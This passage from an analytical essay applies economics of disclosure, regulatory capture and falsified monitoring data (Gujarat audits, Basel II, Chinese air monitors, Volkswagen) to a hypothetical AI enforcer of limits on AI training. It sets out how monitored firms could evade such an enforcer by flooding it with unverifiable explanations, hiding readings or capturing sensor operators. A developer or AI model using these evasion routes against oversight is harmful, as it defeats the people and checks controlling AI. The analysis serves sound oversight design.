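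Now suppose that only 30 of the 100 sites violate the rule. Half of the compliant sites and half of the violators have a working meter, and the enforcer can't tell which ones. The 35 compliant sites with readings show them. The other 65 sites stay silent: 35 compliant sites without readings, 15 violators without readings, and 15 violators hiding theirs. The chance of a violation among the silent sites is 46%, so the enforcer clears them all and misses every violation. If 90% of sites had working meters, only seven compliant sites would be silent. The chance would rise to 81%, and the enforcer would sanction the silent sites. Hiding works here as long as fewer than about 57% of sites have readings, so a firm can benefit from meters that often break. This is one reason for rules that penalise missing data.

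Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only *k* pieces of information out of a larger number. In one equilibrium, the seller always reports the *k* most favourable ones. The buyer therefore assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown, but still learns less than they would from seeing them all. An AI that could process a hundred readings as easily as five would have an advantage over a human official, as long as it knew there were a hundred.

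Sometimes an enforcer knows that a firm is hiding something but cannot act on that knowledge. If the law required direct proof before any sanction, each of the 60 violators in the original example could withhold its reading, and the enforcer would have to clear all 100 sites. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier presume the worst of a party that refuses to cooperate. This would restore the pressure to disclose only if the penalty for refusing were at least as bad for that party as the penalty for the violation.

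### Competing suppliers

Rival firms might tell the enforcer what the monitored party withholds. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) find that a decision maker may not need competition among suppliers of verifiable information to learn everything relevant, if it is strategically sophisticated and knows which facts matter and what the suppliers want. If it lacks that sophistication or knowledge, competition is generally not enough. But when the suppliers' interests are sufficiently opposed, the decision maker needs less sophistication and knowledge. That would help an enforcer of AI rules, because a competitor may know what to ask about a new training method when the enforcer does not.

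Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, restate one of Milgrom and Roberts's conditions for full disclosure, which is that some supplier wants the truth known, whatever it is. The lenient test shows why opposed interests help. Suppose a rival wants the 100 sites sanctioned and can test them too. Each of the 80 passing sites has a 50% chance of being noncompliant. The rival can run a further test on them that identifies a few compliant sites and leaves the rest just over 50%. The enforcer then sanctions nearly all of them. The firm can respond with another test that brings most of those sites back down to 50%. One side or the other can gain from further testing until the enforcer is certain about every site.

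Competition can also reduce what suppliers reveal. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's main example, two drug companies each decide whether to reveal how well their own drug works for each consumer. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for any consumer. Half the consumers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well. If neither company reveals this information, each sells to 25% of consumers, and if both reveal it, each sells to 34%. If only one reveals it, that company sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%. Each company therefore sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does, so consumers learn nothing.

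If each company could also test the other's drug, each would want to expose its rival, and full revelation would be an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that competition is certain not to reduce information, whatever the suppliers want, only if each supplier could produce alone every more informative outcome that all of them could produce together. AI developers rarely meet this condition, because they cannot test one another's unreleased models. Two rival states that each report only on their own data centres don't meet it either.

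Suppliers that can test one another may still share an interest in hiding some facts. If every developer had found a way to train with a third fewer chip-hours, and the enforcer's limit assumed that none had, they could all gain by keeping quiet. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that tests cost nothing and that no supplier can drown out the others with useless messages.

### Same enforcer, different evidence

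In a talk on communication games, Frechette (2017) sorts the standard models by whether the receiver can verify messages and whether the sender commits in advance to how it will report. The other facts in this section also matter. The table applies these models to the original example, in which 60 of 100 sites violate the rule and an unbiased enforcer with perfect reasoning wants only to avoid mistakes. The last row adds a legal limit on what the enforcer may do.

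| What the enforcer has to go on | Sites cleared | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or claims it cannot check | 0 | 40 |
| A test the firm designs and reports honestly | 80 | 40 |
| The same, redesigned by the firm to allow for an independent sensor that is right 60% of the time | 67 | 27 |
| A fully revealing test that the enforcer chooses | 40 | 0 |
| Conclusive readings the firm already holds, with silence counting against it | 40 | 0 |
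| The same, but half the sites truly have no reading | 20 | 20 |
| Conclusive readings the firm already holds, but the law requires direct proof before a sanction | 100 | 60 |

The enforcer's motives and reasoning are the same in every row, but the number of mistakes ranges from 0 to 60. The rows differ in who decides what to measure, whether the enforcer can check the answer, whether it knows that an answer exists, and what it may do when the supplier is silent. Making the enforcer more honest or more intelligent would not reduce the mistakes in any row, because the example already assumes it is perfect in both respects.

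## Why agencies pass on information from the regulated

The enforcer in the previous examples worked with whatever evidence the firm or a sensor gave it. Many agencies could investigate for themselves, but they use the firm's material because it is cheaper. Agrell and Gautier (2010) describe this in *A theory of soft capture*. In their model, the firm and the agency are both better off when the agency passes on the firm's less accurate information, so the firm pays no bribe and the agency promises nothing in return. They offer soft capture as an explanation for why many rulings clearly favour regulated firms, even though researchers find little bribery in Western agencies and only weak evidence that officials are seeking industry jobs.

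### Two reports on a hidden cost

The model has three parties. An overseer, such as a ministry, buys a service from a firm on the public's behalf. As in Laffont and Tirole's account, the firm knows its own costs but the overseer does not. An agency reports to the overseer on what those costs probably are.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the overseer values *q* units of the service at *S(q) = 20q − q²/2*, so one more unit is worth *20 − q* to her. The firm's cost per unit is equally likely to be 3 or 4. If she knew the cost, she would buy 17 units from a low-cost firm or 16 from a high-cost one, and pay what they cost to produce.

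Since the buyer doesn't know the firm's costs, a low-cost firm can claim to be a high-cost one, collect 4 per unit and keep 1. She therefore offers two contracts, and makes the low-cost contract generous enough that a low-cost firm gains nothing by lying. This requires an extra payment of 1 for every unit in the high-cost contract. She can reduce the payment by making the high-cost contract smaller, but then she buys too little when the firm's costs are high. If *ν* is the probability that the firm is low-cost, her best compromise is a high-cost contract of *16 − ν/(1 − ν)* units. At even odds that is 15 units, so a low-cost firm gains 15.

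The agency can improve those odds by investigating, at a cost of *m*. The investigation produces a signal, "low cost" or "high cost", that is right with probability *μR*. The firm can supply its own signal for free, but with a lower accuracy, *μF*. Suppose *μR* is 0.9 and *μF* is 0.7. If the agency investigates and its signal is "low cost", the odds that the firm is low-cost are 9 to 1, and the overseer cuts the high-cost contract from 16 units to 7. If the signal is "high cost", she cuts it only to about 15.9. A low-cost firm gets the first signal 90% of the time, so it expects to gain 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 15.9, or about 7.9.

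| Accuracy of the signal | High-cost contract after "low cost" | High-cost contract after "high cost" | Low-cost firm's expected gain | Overseer's expected surplus before paying the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no information) | 15 | 15 | 15 | 128.5 |
| 0.7 | 13.7 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 128.7 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 15.9 | 7.9 | 130.3 |

The overseer can see whether the agency has delivered a signal, but not how accurate it is or who produced it, so she pays *m* for any signal. An agency that forwards the firm's signal keeps *m*, which it would otherwise spend entirely on investigating. A low-cost firm also prefers forwarding, which gives it 14.2 instead of 7.9, and a high-cost firm gains nothing either way. The firm only has to send its study to the agency, and the two don't need to trust each other or discuss the arrangement.

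The firm can profit from noise alone, even if its signal isn't biased in its favour. The signal here is wrong equally often about low-cost and high-cost firms, unlike in the lenient test described earlier, where the firm chose which mistakes the enforcer would make.

The figure of 14.2 is for an overseer who knows the signal's true accuracy. If she believes it is 0.9 when it is really 0.7, she cuts the high-cost contract too much, and a low-cost firm gains only about 9.7. But she often makes that cut when the firm's costs really are high, and her own surplus falls to about 125.3, below the 128.5 she would have had with no signal. In this example, the overseer loses far more by trusting the agency too much than she does from the inaccuracy itself.

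### When the overseer puts up with it

Once the overseer understands that the agency is passing on the firm's signal, she has three options. She can close the agency and act on even odds, give the signal only the weight it deserves, or pay the agency for accuracy.

Accepting the firm's signal still costs her *m*, even though the signal cost nothing to make. If she paid less, the agency would never have a reason to investigate. The firm would then risk nothing by staying silent, so it would send no signal.

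To pay for accuracy, the overseer needs some later sign of whether the signal was right. In the model she gets one when the firm picks a contract, because its choice reveals its true cost. Suppose she pays a bonus *b* only if the signal was right. An agency that investigates expects *0.9b − m*, and one that forwards the firm's signal expects *0.7b*. The agency investigates only if *0.2b ≥ m*, so the bonus has to be at least *m/(μR − μF)*, here *5m*. The working paper treats *5m* as the expected cost, but the overseer pays the bonus only nine times in ten, so the average cost is *4.5m*. *Soft regulatory capture* (Pflüger 2020), a master's thesis that restates the version Agrell and Gautier (2017) published, includes this correction in its formula.

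If *m* is 0.1, paying for accuracy leaves the overseer about 1.3 better off than having no agency, and accepting the firm's signal leaves her only 0.09 better off, so she should pay. But if the firm's signal had an accuracy of 0.85, the agency's advantage would shrink to 0.05 and the bonus would rise to *20m*. Paying for accuracy would then leave her slightly worse off than closing the agency, while accepting the firm's signal would leave her 0.86 better off, so she would knowingly tolerate soft capture.

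Paying the agency for accuracy also gives firms a reason to bribe it again. A low-cost firm would pay up to about 1.8 to stop a real investigation, so the bonus has to be worth more to the agency than the bribe. If half of any bribe reached the agency and the rest was lost in hiding it, the average cost of the bonus would rise from 0.45 to about 2.45. The overseer would then do better to accept even the signal with an accuracy of 0.7 than to pay the bonus.

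### What a capable agency changes

Agrell and Gautier also consider a firm that can choose how accurate its information is. They find that its choice depends on how well the agency would investigate. The firm wants to supply the least accurate information it can without prompting the overseer to pay for a real investigation.

In the example, with *m* at 0.1 and no bribery, an agency capable of 0.9 accuracy forces the firm to supply a signal that is about 0.82 accurate. An agency capable of only 0.8 gets a signal that is about 0.66 accurate. Neither agency investigates anything. If the agency could manage only 0.7, paying for accuracy would never be worthwhile, so the firm could send a nearly useless signal. The overseer would then do best to close the agency, which gives a low-cost firm the full 15.

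The analysts at such an agency are useful even though they only forward other people's work, because that work would get worse if an overseer dismissed them. An overseer who looked only at their daily work might miss this and conclude that they were a waste of money. Agrell and Gautier call an employee who is useful in this way an "analyst in being".

### Vinyl chloride and Swedish electricity

Agrell and Gautier's main illustration is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces. Between 1971 and 2004, they report, the number of workers it covered doubled to 115 million while its staff fell from 2,300 to 2,100. In 1974 OSHA limited workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a carcinogenic gas used to make PVC plastic. According to Agrell and Gautier, it relied on industry consultants' estimate that compliance would cost $1 billion. Firms actually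 spent $228 million to $278 million.

They took these figures from *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress. That study gives a different account of who was responsible. The $1 billion estimate came from OSHA's own technical consultant. The cover of Foster D. Snell's *Appendices to Preliminary Report* (1974), part of a study of the proposed rule's economic effects, bears a contract number and is addressed to an OSHA official, which is consistent with this. OSHA never adopted the estimate, and it was not captured, softly or otherwise, on the limit itself. It cut the permitted exposure from 500 parts per million to 1, although both its consultant and the industry argued that this was infeasible.

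The deadline is better evidence for the model. OSHA allowed seven years for the engineering work, and the industry finished in about 18 months. The Office of Technology Assessment thinks the lack of independent analysis and outside review left OSHA vulnerable to the industry's claims about the difficulties. The consultant and the industry had both submitted their estimates after the public hearings, so few outsiders examined them. But the Office also notes that no plant had yet shown how to meet the limit, and that nobody foresaw a new production process that came into commercial use within a year. The vinyl chloride makers may therefore not have known their own costs, whereas the firm in the model knows its cost and hides it.

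The same study's results for other rules are mixed, although Agrell and Gautier describe them as similar. Textile mills spent about $83 million a year to comply with the cotton dust rule, while OSHA had estimated $280 million. But complying with the rule on ethylene oxide, a sterilising gas, cost hospitals somewhat more than OSHA expected. The Office of Technology Assessment attributes much of the cotton dust error to OSHA's caution. To be sure of proving that the rule was feasible, OSHA based its estimate on conventional equipment, but the mills modernised their machinery instead. An estimate that turns out too high is therefore weak evidence that anyone supplied bad information.

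A Swedish case in the same working paper fits the model better. Sweden's energy regulator oversaw 180 electricity distributors, and the government had told it to regulate the quality of their service. In 2001 it endorsed a voluntary scheme, written by the distributors' trade association, for compensating customers after power cuts. Parliament later pressed the regulator again for rules of its own. The regulator's final proposal drew on the structure and compensation amounts of the industry's scheme. Agrell and Gautier do not show that independent rules would have been stricter, so the case is stronger evidence that the regulator passed on the industry's information than that doing so caused harm.

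### An AI that could investigate but need not

No one has tested the model on an AI agency, but it suggests that if nobody could bribe the AI, the overseer would not have to pay to outbid the firm. In the example, the average bonus would fall from 2.45 to 0.45, which is low enough to make paying for accuracy worthwhile again.

An AI also has no obvious use for the *m* it would save. Pflüger extends the model to an agency that dislikes colluding, and treats the dislike as a cost *c*. If *c* is at least as large as *m*, the agency never forwards the firm's signal. If *c* is smaller, the agency forwards the signal just as before, unless the overseer also pays for accuracy, in which case the dislike reduces the bonus she needs to offer. A designer might try to train such a dislike into an AI, but it would have to at least match the cost of investigating in every case, including the expensive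 ones.

Somebody still has to pay for the AI's investigations, and an operator with a fixed budget might tell it to investigate only when a firm's report looks wrong. Training that rewarded the AI for closing cases quickly would have much the same effect as letting a human agency keep the money it saved by not investigating. And an AI that could inspect only 20 of 500 sites would have to rely on the firms' figures for the other 480.

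How far AI would lower *m* depends on how much of it is spent on analysis and how much on collection. Analysis includes reading accounts, modelling a process and comparing one plant with another, and AI could make it very cheap. Collection includes taking samples, visiting sites and installing meters. Suppose 0.03 of the 0.1 in the example goes on analysis and 0.07 on collection. If analysis became free, the accuracy the firm has to supply would rise only from about 0.82 to 0.84. If the whole cost fell to 0.01, the required accuracy would be 0.88. Someone judging a proposed AI enforcer should therefore ask for its collection budget separately, because a large saving on analysis could make the total look better than it is.

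The overseer would still have difficulty seeing where a signal came from, because an AI can write an equally polished report from its own measurements or from the firm's. A log of the files the AI opened would be of limited help, since a file on the agency's own server may contain readings that the firm took. If polished reports led officials to assume the AI had an accuracy of 0.9 when its sources supported only 0.7, they would be in the same position as the overseer whose surplus fell to 125.3.

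The bonus for accuracy is harder to apply to an AI enforcer. It works in the model because the firm's choice of contract eventually reveals the truth. But if a data centre hides a forbidden training run and passes inspection, nothing afterwards reveals the run. Nobody would know about the mistake, so neither a payment to the operator nor a training reward for the AI could penalise it. Most of the errors that did come to light would be false accusations, because firms have every reason to contest them. An AI that learned only from those errors would become steadily more willing to believe what firms told it.

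### Flooding an agency that wants to resist

Soft capture requires an agency that is willing to save itself work. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, the law professor Wendy Wagner (2010) describes how a participant can control decisions even when officials are determined to resist, by supplying so much detailed, technical material that other participants cannot keep up.

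Wagner writes about American rulemaking, particularly the Environmental Protection Agency's rules on pollution and toxic substances. The law requires an agency to consider everything that interested parties submit, and does not limit how much they may send. It also does not require them to pick out what matters, an omission she calls "filter failure". The courts make this worse because they may refuse to hear an argument that a party did not first put to the agency, so a careful lawyer submits every possible argument. A well-funded firm can add letters, calls, meetings, memoranda and petitions for reconsideration throughout the life of a rule.

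Large filings leave agency staff short of time, but they may do more damage by exhausting the other participants. Wagner writes that a firm doesn't have to persuade its opponents and "need only wear them down". Suppose a firm files 10,000 pages and the deadline is 60 working days away. An agency team that reads 200 pages a day finishes in 50 days. A public interest group whose one analyst reads 50 pages a day gets through only 3,000 by the deadline. If the group withdraws, the agency has still read everything, but it has lost the participant most likely to say which pages were wrong.

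She adds that this can happen unintentionally, because each party is only protecting itself against a later appeal. An accidental flood of information would not count as capture, but an enforcer would still have to handle it.

Howard Learner (2011), in *Comments on Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, accepts most of this diagnosis. He heads a public interest environmental law organisation, so his side usually submits fewer pages. But he thinks Wagner makes agencies sound too helpless. Trial judges issue orders that confine a case to the issues that matter, and agencies could learn to manage their proceedings in the same way. He also objects to treating an agency as an umpire between competing parties, because its job is to protect the public whether or not anyone argues on the public's behalf.

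Learner also sees some forces working against the flood. Consumer groups once had to fight utilities for financial documents that are now easy to find online. Advocates with little money can concentrate on the two or three points that decide the case. They can also find rich allies. Nuclear and natural gas companies, which compete with coal, have sided with environmental groups on pollution limits for coal plants. Learner draws on his experience as a practitioner and doesn't count how often such alliances form. These alliances also depend on a rival industry that gains from a strict rule, and an enforcer of AI limits might not find one if every developer wanted the limits loosened.

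Wagner and Learner disagree most sharply over her suggestion that a small team of experts inside the agency draft the first version of a rule in complete isolation from interested parties. "Oh, come on," Learner replies. He doubts that anyone involved would be neutral, and tells readers to check who pays the outside analysts who would advise the team. He prefers public funding for groups that could not otherwise take part, which some American states already provide in disputes over utility prices.

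An AI agency could read the firm's 10,000 pages in an afternoon, and so could an AI working for the public interest group. That would remove much of the advantage Wagner describes, if the group could afford a comparable system and had access to the same files. The firm could also use AI to produce 10 million pages as easily as 10,000, though length alone would then give it less of an advantage.

A firm that understood this would submit claims that are slow to check. Suppose an enforcer flags 40 unexplained jumps in a data centre's power use. The operator sends a different explanation for each, such as a cooling fault, a batch of defective chips, or a test of the backup supply. The AI reads all 40 in seconds and finds each one plausible and consistent with the operator's records. Verifying any one of them would take a site visit or an interview, and the enforcer can do only five of these before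 its deadline. It has to accept the other 35 explanations or reject them without evidence. Flooding the enforcer this way would exploit the same shortage as soft capture, because the AI can read far more information than it can collect.

Wagner confines her argument to rulemaking, and an AI enforcing a few fixed rules would leave fewer questions to argue about. Its designers could also leave out the duty to consider everything. But people would still have to write and revise the AI's rules, and firms could flood them with information as they do agencies now. People would probably also hear appeals against the AI's decisions. A judge given the operator's 40 explanations and the AI's 40 replies would be as short of time as the officials Wagner describes, and would have to find out which five explanations the AI had actually checked.

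## What independent measurements have shown about supplied data

An independent measurement of the same thing is better evidence of false reporting than a cost estimate that turned out too high. Researchers have sent engineers to factories soon after the factories' own auditors visited, compared banks' forecasts with the defaults that followed, and checked readings from cities' pollution monitors against satellite data.

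A false report does not by itself amount to capture, because the regulator might disbelieve it, or might believe it and still make the same decision. A party can also change decisions with readings that are all true, as the firm with the lenient test did.

### Auditors chosen and paid by the factory

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution must send the state's pollution control board a yearly audit. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the board on all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

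About half of the factories kept the existing system. Near the end of the second year, engineers arrived unannounced at some of them and measured the same pollutants at the same points as the auditors had. The auditors had reported 7% of these factories as over the limit for particulates (soot and dust in chimney gases), but the engineers found 59% over it. So at least 55% of the factories that passed this part of the audit were over the limit.

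The pattern of the readings suggests that auditors invented many of them. Auditors reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. Auditors also reported some very clean factories as dirtier than they were, which makes sense only if nobody had taken a proper measurement. The prices fit this explanation. Factories that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. Some of the gap between the auditors' and engineers' readings could still reflect a real difference in emissions, because factories knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day.

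For the other half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central fund, and had engineers recheck a random 20% of their readings. In the second year, they also paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000. About 29 in every 100 readings falsely showed compliance under the old system, compared with about 5 under the new one. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the factories in the new one, so the improvement did not come from selecting more honest auditors.

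Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each change contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses had an effect of their own. Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the new system still placed 39% of factories just under the particulate limit, while the engineers found 14% there.

The board's officials did not believe the false audits and gave them little more than a formal review. The board was not lenient when it had evidence of its own. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the sampled factories at least once. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or ordered a disconnection over 70% of the time.

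Duflo and colleagues also considered whether capture had affected the limit itself. If the authorities had set the limit where factories could just meet it, even accurate readings would cluster below it. The engineers found no such cluster, so the researchers rejected that explanation.

Although the board's officials distrusted the old audits and were willing to punish violators, the false audits probably still protected factories by depriving the board of evidence it would have used. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations at the factories with the new audits. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because almost all of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. Those factories had little reason to clean up unless they expected the board to act on accurate reports.

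### Banks that estimated their own risk

The officials in Gujarat could ignore a report they distrusted. Under Basel II, international banking rules that Germany introduced in 2007, a formula used a bank's own estimates to set its legal obligations.

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that losses fall on shareholders first. Before Basel II, the rules set a flat capital requirement for each broad category of loans. Basel II let a bank hold less capital against safer loans if supervisors had approved its risk models. The bank estimated the probability that a borrower would default within the next year, and a formula converted that estimate into a capital requirement. Banks designed and calibrated the models themselves, and many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters.

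Supervisors approved loan portfolios one at a time, so a company might owe money to two banks, one whose loan was already under the new rules and one whose loan was still waiting for approval. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default, but a low estimate reduced the capital requirement only for the first. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) found that estimates under the new rules were 22 to 29% lower for the same company in the same year. For a typical borrower, with an estimated default probability of 0.38%, a gap that size reduced the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%.

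Behn and colleagues then compared the estimates with actual defaults. If the formula had used the actual default rates, the banks would have had to hold €34.7 billion (76%) more capital against these loans. In an earlier version of the paper, they put the understatement at 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The understatement appeared in every year until their data ended in 2012, through a downturn and a recovery. Basel III, the next version of the rules, kept the banks' models but added some corrections.

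Banks understated risk most where they gained most from doing so. Banks short of capital gave lower estimates than other banks did for the same company. The gap was also larger for apparently safe borrowers, for whom a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital. Only the largest banks could afford the new system, and they gained at the expense of smaller competitors, increasing their lending by about 9% relative to banks that stayed with the old one.

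The lasting shift in the supervisors' requirements toward the banks' interests meets most of the definition of capture, but it is less clear that the banks intended it. Their estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when those loans moved to the new rules, so banks do not seem to have deliberately lowered them. The additional error came from new lending. For loans made in the year after the reform, banks' estimates understated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009 than for loans made in the year before it, and by about 1 point more in 2010. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

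But the banks charged higher interest on the loans under the new rules, which suggests their lending staff knew these loans were riskier than the reported estimates implied. The mismatch between capital requirements and losses was worse under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs. Behn and colleagues think the most natural interpretation is that banks used their discretion to reduce their requirements, though they accept others are possible.

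An AI enforcer that applied a fixed rule to supplied figures would be in much the same position as the Basel formula. Someone might notice that the figures were wrong by comparing them with the interest rates the banks set. The banks had their own money at stake when they set those rates, which seem to have predicted defaults better than the estimates they gave their supervisors.

### Replacing the reporter with a sensor

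A regulator can respond to false reports by having a machine take the measurement and send it in directly. China did this with its urban air pollution monitors, one city at a time. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) ran 654 separate statistical comparisons of reported pollution immediately before and after the day of each switch. The switch would not itself make the air dirtier, so a sudden jump in reported pollution that day would point to a problem with the earlier reports.

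When monitoring was automated, reported levels of PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) immediately rose by 35% and stayed at the higher level. If the automated readings were right, the earlier reports had understated pollution by about 26%. Greenstone and colleagues found larger understatements in poorer cities and cities with dirtier air. They describe the earlier information as imperfect as well as biased, so some of the jump may have come from better instruments.

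Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after the switch. Residents had apparently trusted the old figures and bought less protection than they would have with accurate ones. This is good evidence that the reports misled the public, but it does not show whether they also led the central government to treat cities more leniently.

It is harder to get accurate readings from sensors housed by the monitored party. Chinese coal power plants have sensors that continuously report the sulphur dioxide in their chimneys. After a July 2014 deadline for meeting tighter limits, the reported concentrations fell by 13.9%. Satellite measurements showed a fall about half as large on average, according to *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018).

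That difference does not prove cheating, because a satellite picks up sulphur dioxide from every source in an area, so a real 13.9% cut at the power plants could produce a smaller fall in the satellite data. The differences between areas are more suspicious. Karplus and colleagues found that sensors and satellites agreed less where the limits had tightened most. Plants there had to make the largest cuts, so they had the most to gain from a low reading.

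### Accurate readings of the wrong thing

A monitored party that cannot alter a reading may be able to alter what the instrument measures. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had done this with its diesel cars. Software in the cars detected the official laboratory test and ran the emission controls fully only during it. The laboratory's instruments worked properly, but the cars polluted more in normal use than in the test. Researchers found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

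American regulators had approved the cars on the basis of the laboratory results, so for years their decisions favoured the company. They acted against it once they had better evidence. When decisions have shifted only because of false information, correcting it may be enough to reverse the shift. Correction would be less likely to work on officials who had been bribed or had come to share the company's outlook.

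A city can achieve something similar if it knows when a monitor will run. Under the US Clean Air Act, some monitors take one reading every six days. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellites to observe the days in between and found significantly worse air than on monitored days. The difference came from short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially when a city was at high risk of breaking the standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests local governments helped organise the cuts.

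Suppose the limit is 35 units, and a city's air pollution is at 40 for five days and 34 on the sixth, the only day the monitor runs. The true average is 39, but the official record contains only readings of 34, so the city passes without anyone having falsified data.

Some city governments have also concentrated their clean-up efforts around monitoring stations. *Under the Spotlight*, a study of whether firms cut pollution around investors' visits, cites research by Yang and colleagues that found this in Chinese cities whose environmental targets depended on monitored pollution.

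The monitor's operator can also switch it off. In the United States, local governments run air monitors and also issue public alerts when they forecast bad air. To detect deliberate shutdowns, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors were off more often on alert days. They first examined a Jersey City monitor that was suspected of having been shut down deliberately during a 2013 traffic jam, and found that its sampling rate was 33% lower on alert days. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found groups of monitors with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas.

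Instruments might also fail more often in bad conditions for innocent reasons, so a link between failures and alert days does not prove that the failures at any one monitor were deliberate. The same doubt protected the violators in the earlier example of sites with broken meters.

An AI enforcer could check every submitted number in these cases and find no errors. It would also need to notice when and where the readings were taken, and have another source for the times and places they missed. Mu and colleagues consider two such sources, estimates that fill in the missing readings and remote sensing, either of which would make it less rewarding to shut down a monitor at a convenient time.

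### Capturing the firm that runs the monitors

China's automated stations are also the case closest to capture in the full sense. City governments at first ran the stations, while the central government judged city leaders partly on the results. According to *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026), a common trick was to spray water near the sensors, which lowers particle readings. Officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, took it out when the readings became implausibly low, and put it back when pollution rose.

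The central government responded by taking the stations away from the cities. It lacked the trained staff to run almost 1,500 of them, so it held a tender and hired six private firms to run them from the start of 2016. To keep the firms independent of the cities, it paid their operating costs itself and assigned each firm cities scattered across several provinces, so that close local ties would be harder to form. But it let the firms sell other services to the cities whose air they were measuring.

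Cities soon began to buy from the firms that ran their monitoring stations. Fisman and colleagues studied pairs of cities and firms that did business at some point between 2015 and 2018. Before the reform, such a pair had about a 12.5% chance of signing a contract in any quarter. After it, the chance rose by 16.6 percentage points more if the firm ran that city's stations than if it was one of the other five firms. The contracts were mostly for monitoring work in industrial zones and less urban areas.

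The increase came from cities whose party secretary, the most powerful local official, was 57 or younger when a national political congress met in 2018. Older officials had little chance of promotion, and their cities showed no increase.

After a city signed its first contract with its own operator, the stations reported 3.3 to 5% less pollution, depending on the measure, but satellite estimates of fine particles within 10 kilometres of the stations did not change. Rain normally lowers the readings by washing particles out of the air, but it lowered them by less after a contract. This would be expected if somebody was already spraying water on dry days.

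Cities chose whether to sign, and the ones that did were more polluted to begin with, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised experiment. Satellite estimates are also much less precise than ground readings and could miss a small improvement. But the two kinds of measurement moved together before the contracts and diverged immediately afterwards. Fisman and colleagues found an even larger effect when they compared these cities with others that had signed contracts at the same time with one of the other five firms. A city's preference for buying from a firm it has come to know would not explain why the readings fell and the satellite estimates did not. Fisman and colleagues infer an implicit bargain from this pattern, though nobody has produced evidence of an explicit one.

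If they are right, the cities captured the operators. The true pollution level provides the standard that Carpenter and Moss ask for. The readings shifted away from it in the cities' favour, and the contracts were a deliberate act that plausibly caused the shift. The operators were supposed to be the central government's independent source, but they had the authority only to measure, not to punish. The cities would therefore have captured the enforcer's supplier of information rather than the enforcer itself.

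Fisman and colleagues also compared penalties for factories within 15 kilometres of a station with those for factories 30 to 45 kilometres away, whose emissions were unlikely to affect its readings. After a contract, the nearby factories' chance of an air pollution penalty in any quarter fell by 2.2 percentage points relative to the distant ones. The average chance beforehand was 2.9%. Most of the difference came from harsher treatment of the distant factories, whose chance rose by an estimated 1.8 points, while the nearby factories' chance fell by only about 0.4 points. Penalties for other kinds of pollution, such as water and noise, showed no similar pattern.

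The factories far from the stations tended to be smaller and to pollute less. A city with an obliging operator could therefore go easier on its most productive polluters, because it no longer needed to clean the air around the stations to get a good result. Local environmental bureaus imposed these penalties, and they belong to the governments that the monitoring was meant to check, so the change in penalties shows how the monitored party used this freedom. The false readings were meant to influence the central government's decisions about promoting city leaders, which Fisman and colleagues did not measure.

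The understatement of up to 5% is small compared with the 35% jump that followed automation, but it may have had a large effect on real pollution. Among cities that were initially more polluted, fine particle levels improved by about 0.56 micrograms per cubic metre less in those that signed contracts with their operators. An earlier study had estimated the total benefit of real-time monitoring at 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms. By this rough calculation, the contracts cancelled 65% to 130% of that benefit.

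The stations' equipment was automatic, and the operators did not depend on the cities for their monitoring fees. Anyone assessing an AI enforcer's sources should therefore look at all business between a sensor's operator and the monitored party, including contracts unrelated to the sensor.

### When supplied figures were accurate

Researchers usually investigate reports they already have some reason to doubt, so these studies cannot show how common false reporting is. They also found some accurate reporting. Among the more than 1,300 American monitors, the suspicious groups were all in 14 metropolitan areas.

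The German banks are a more informative example, because the same institutions produced both good and bad figures. Their estimates for loans not yet moved to the new system did not have the same downward bias. The banks had the same expertise in both cases, and sometimes the same borrowers, but a low estimate reduced the capital they had to hold only for loans already in the new system.

A supplier's past accuracy is a weak guide to how it will behave under a new rule. Suppose an AI enforcer's designers spend a trial year comparing data centres' reports of their power use with the local utility's meters, and find an average error of 1%. No limit on power use applies during the trial, so the operators have nothing to gain from a false report. The result would show that the operators can report accurately, but the designers would need to repeat the comparison after a limit took effect to learn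 whether the operators still do.

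## States that can withdraw cooperation from an inspectorate

A national regulator can usually get a court order to enter a factory, but international inspectors mostly rely on a government's permission to enter its country, and the government can withdraw it. This gives the government access leverage, which is the influence a monitored party gains from being able to reduce or end future access.

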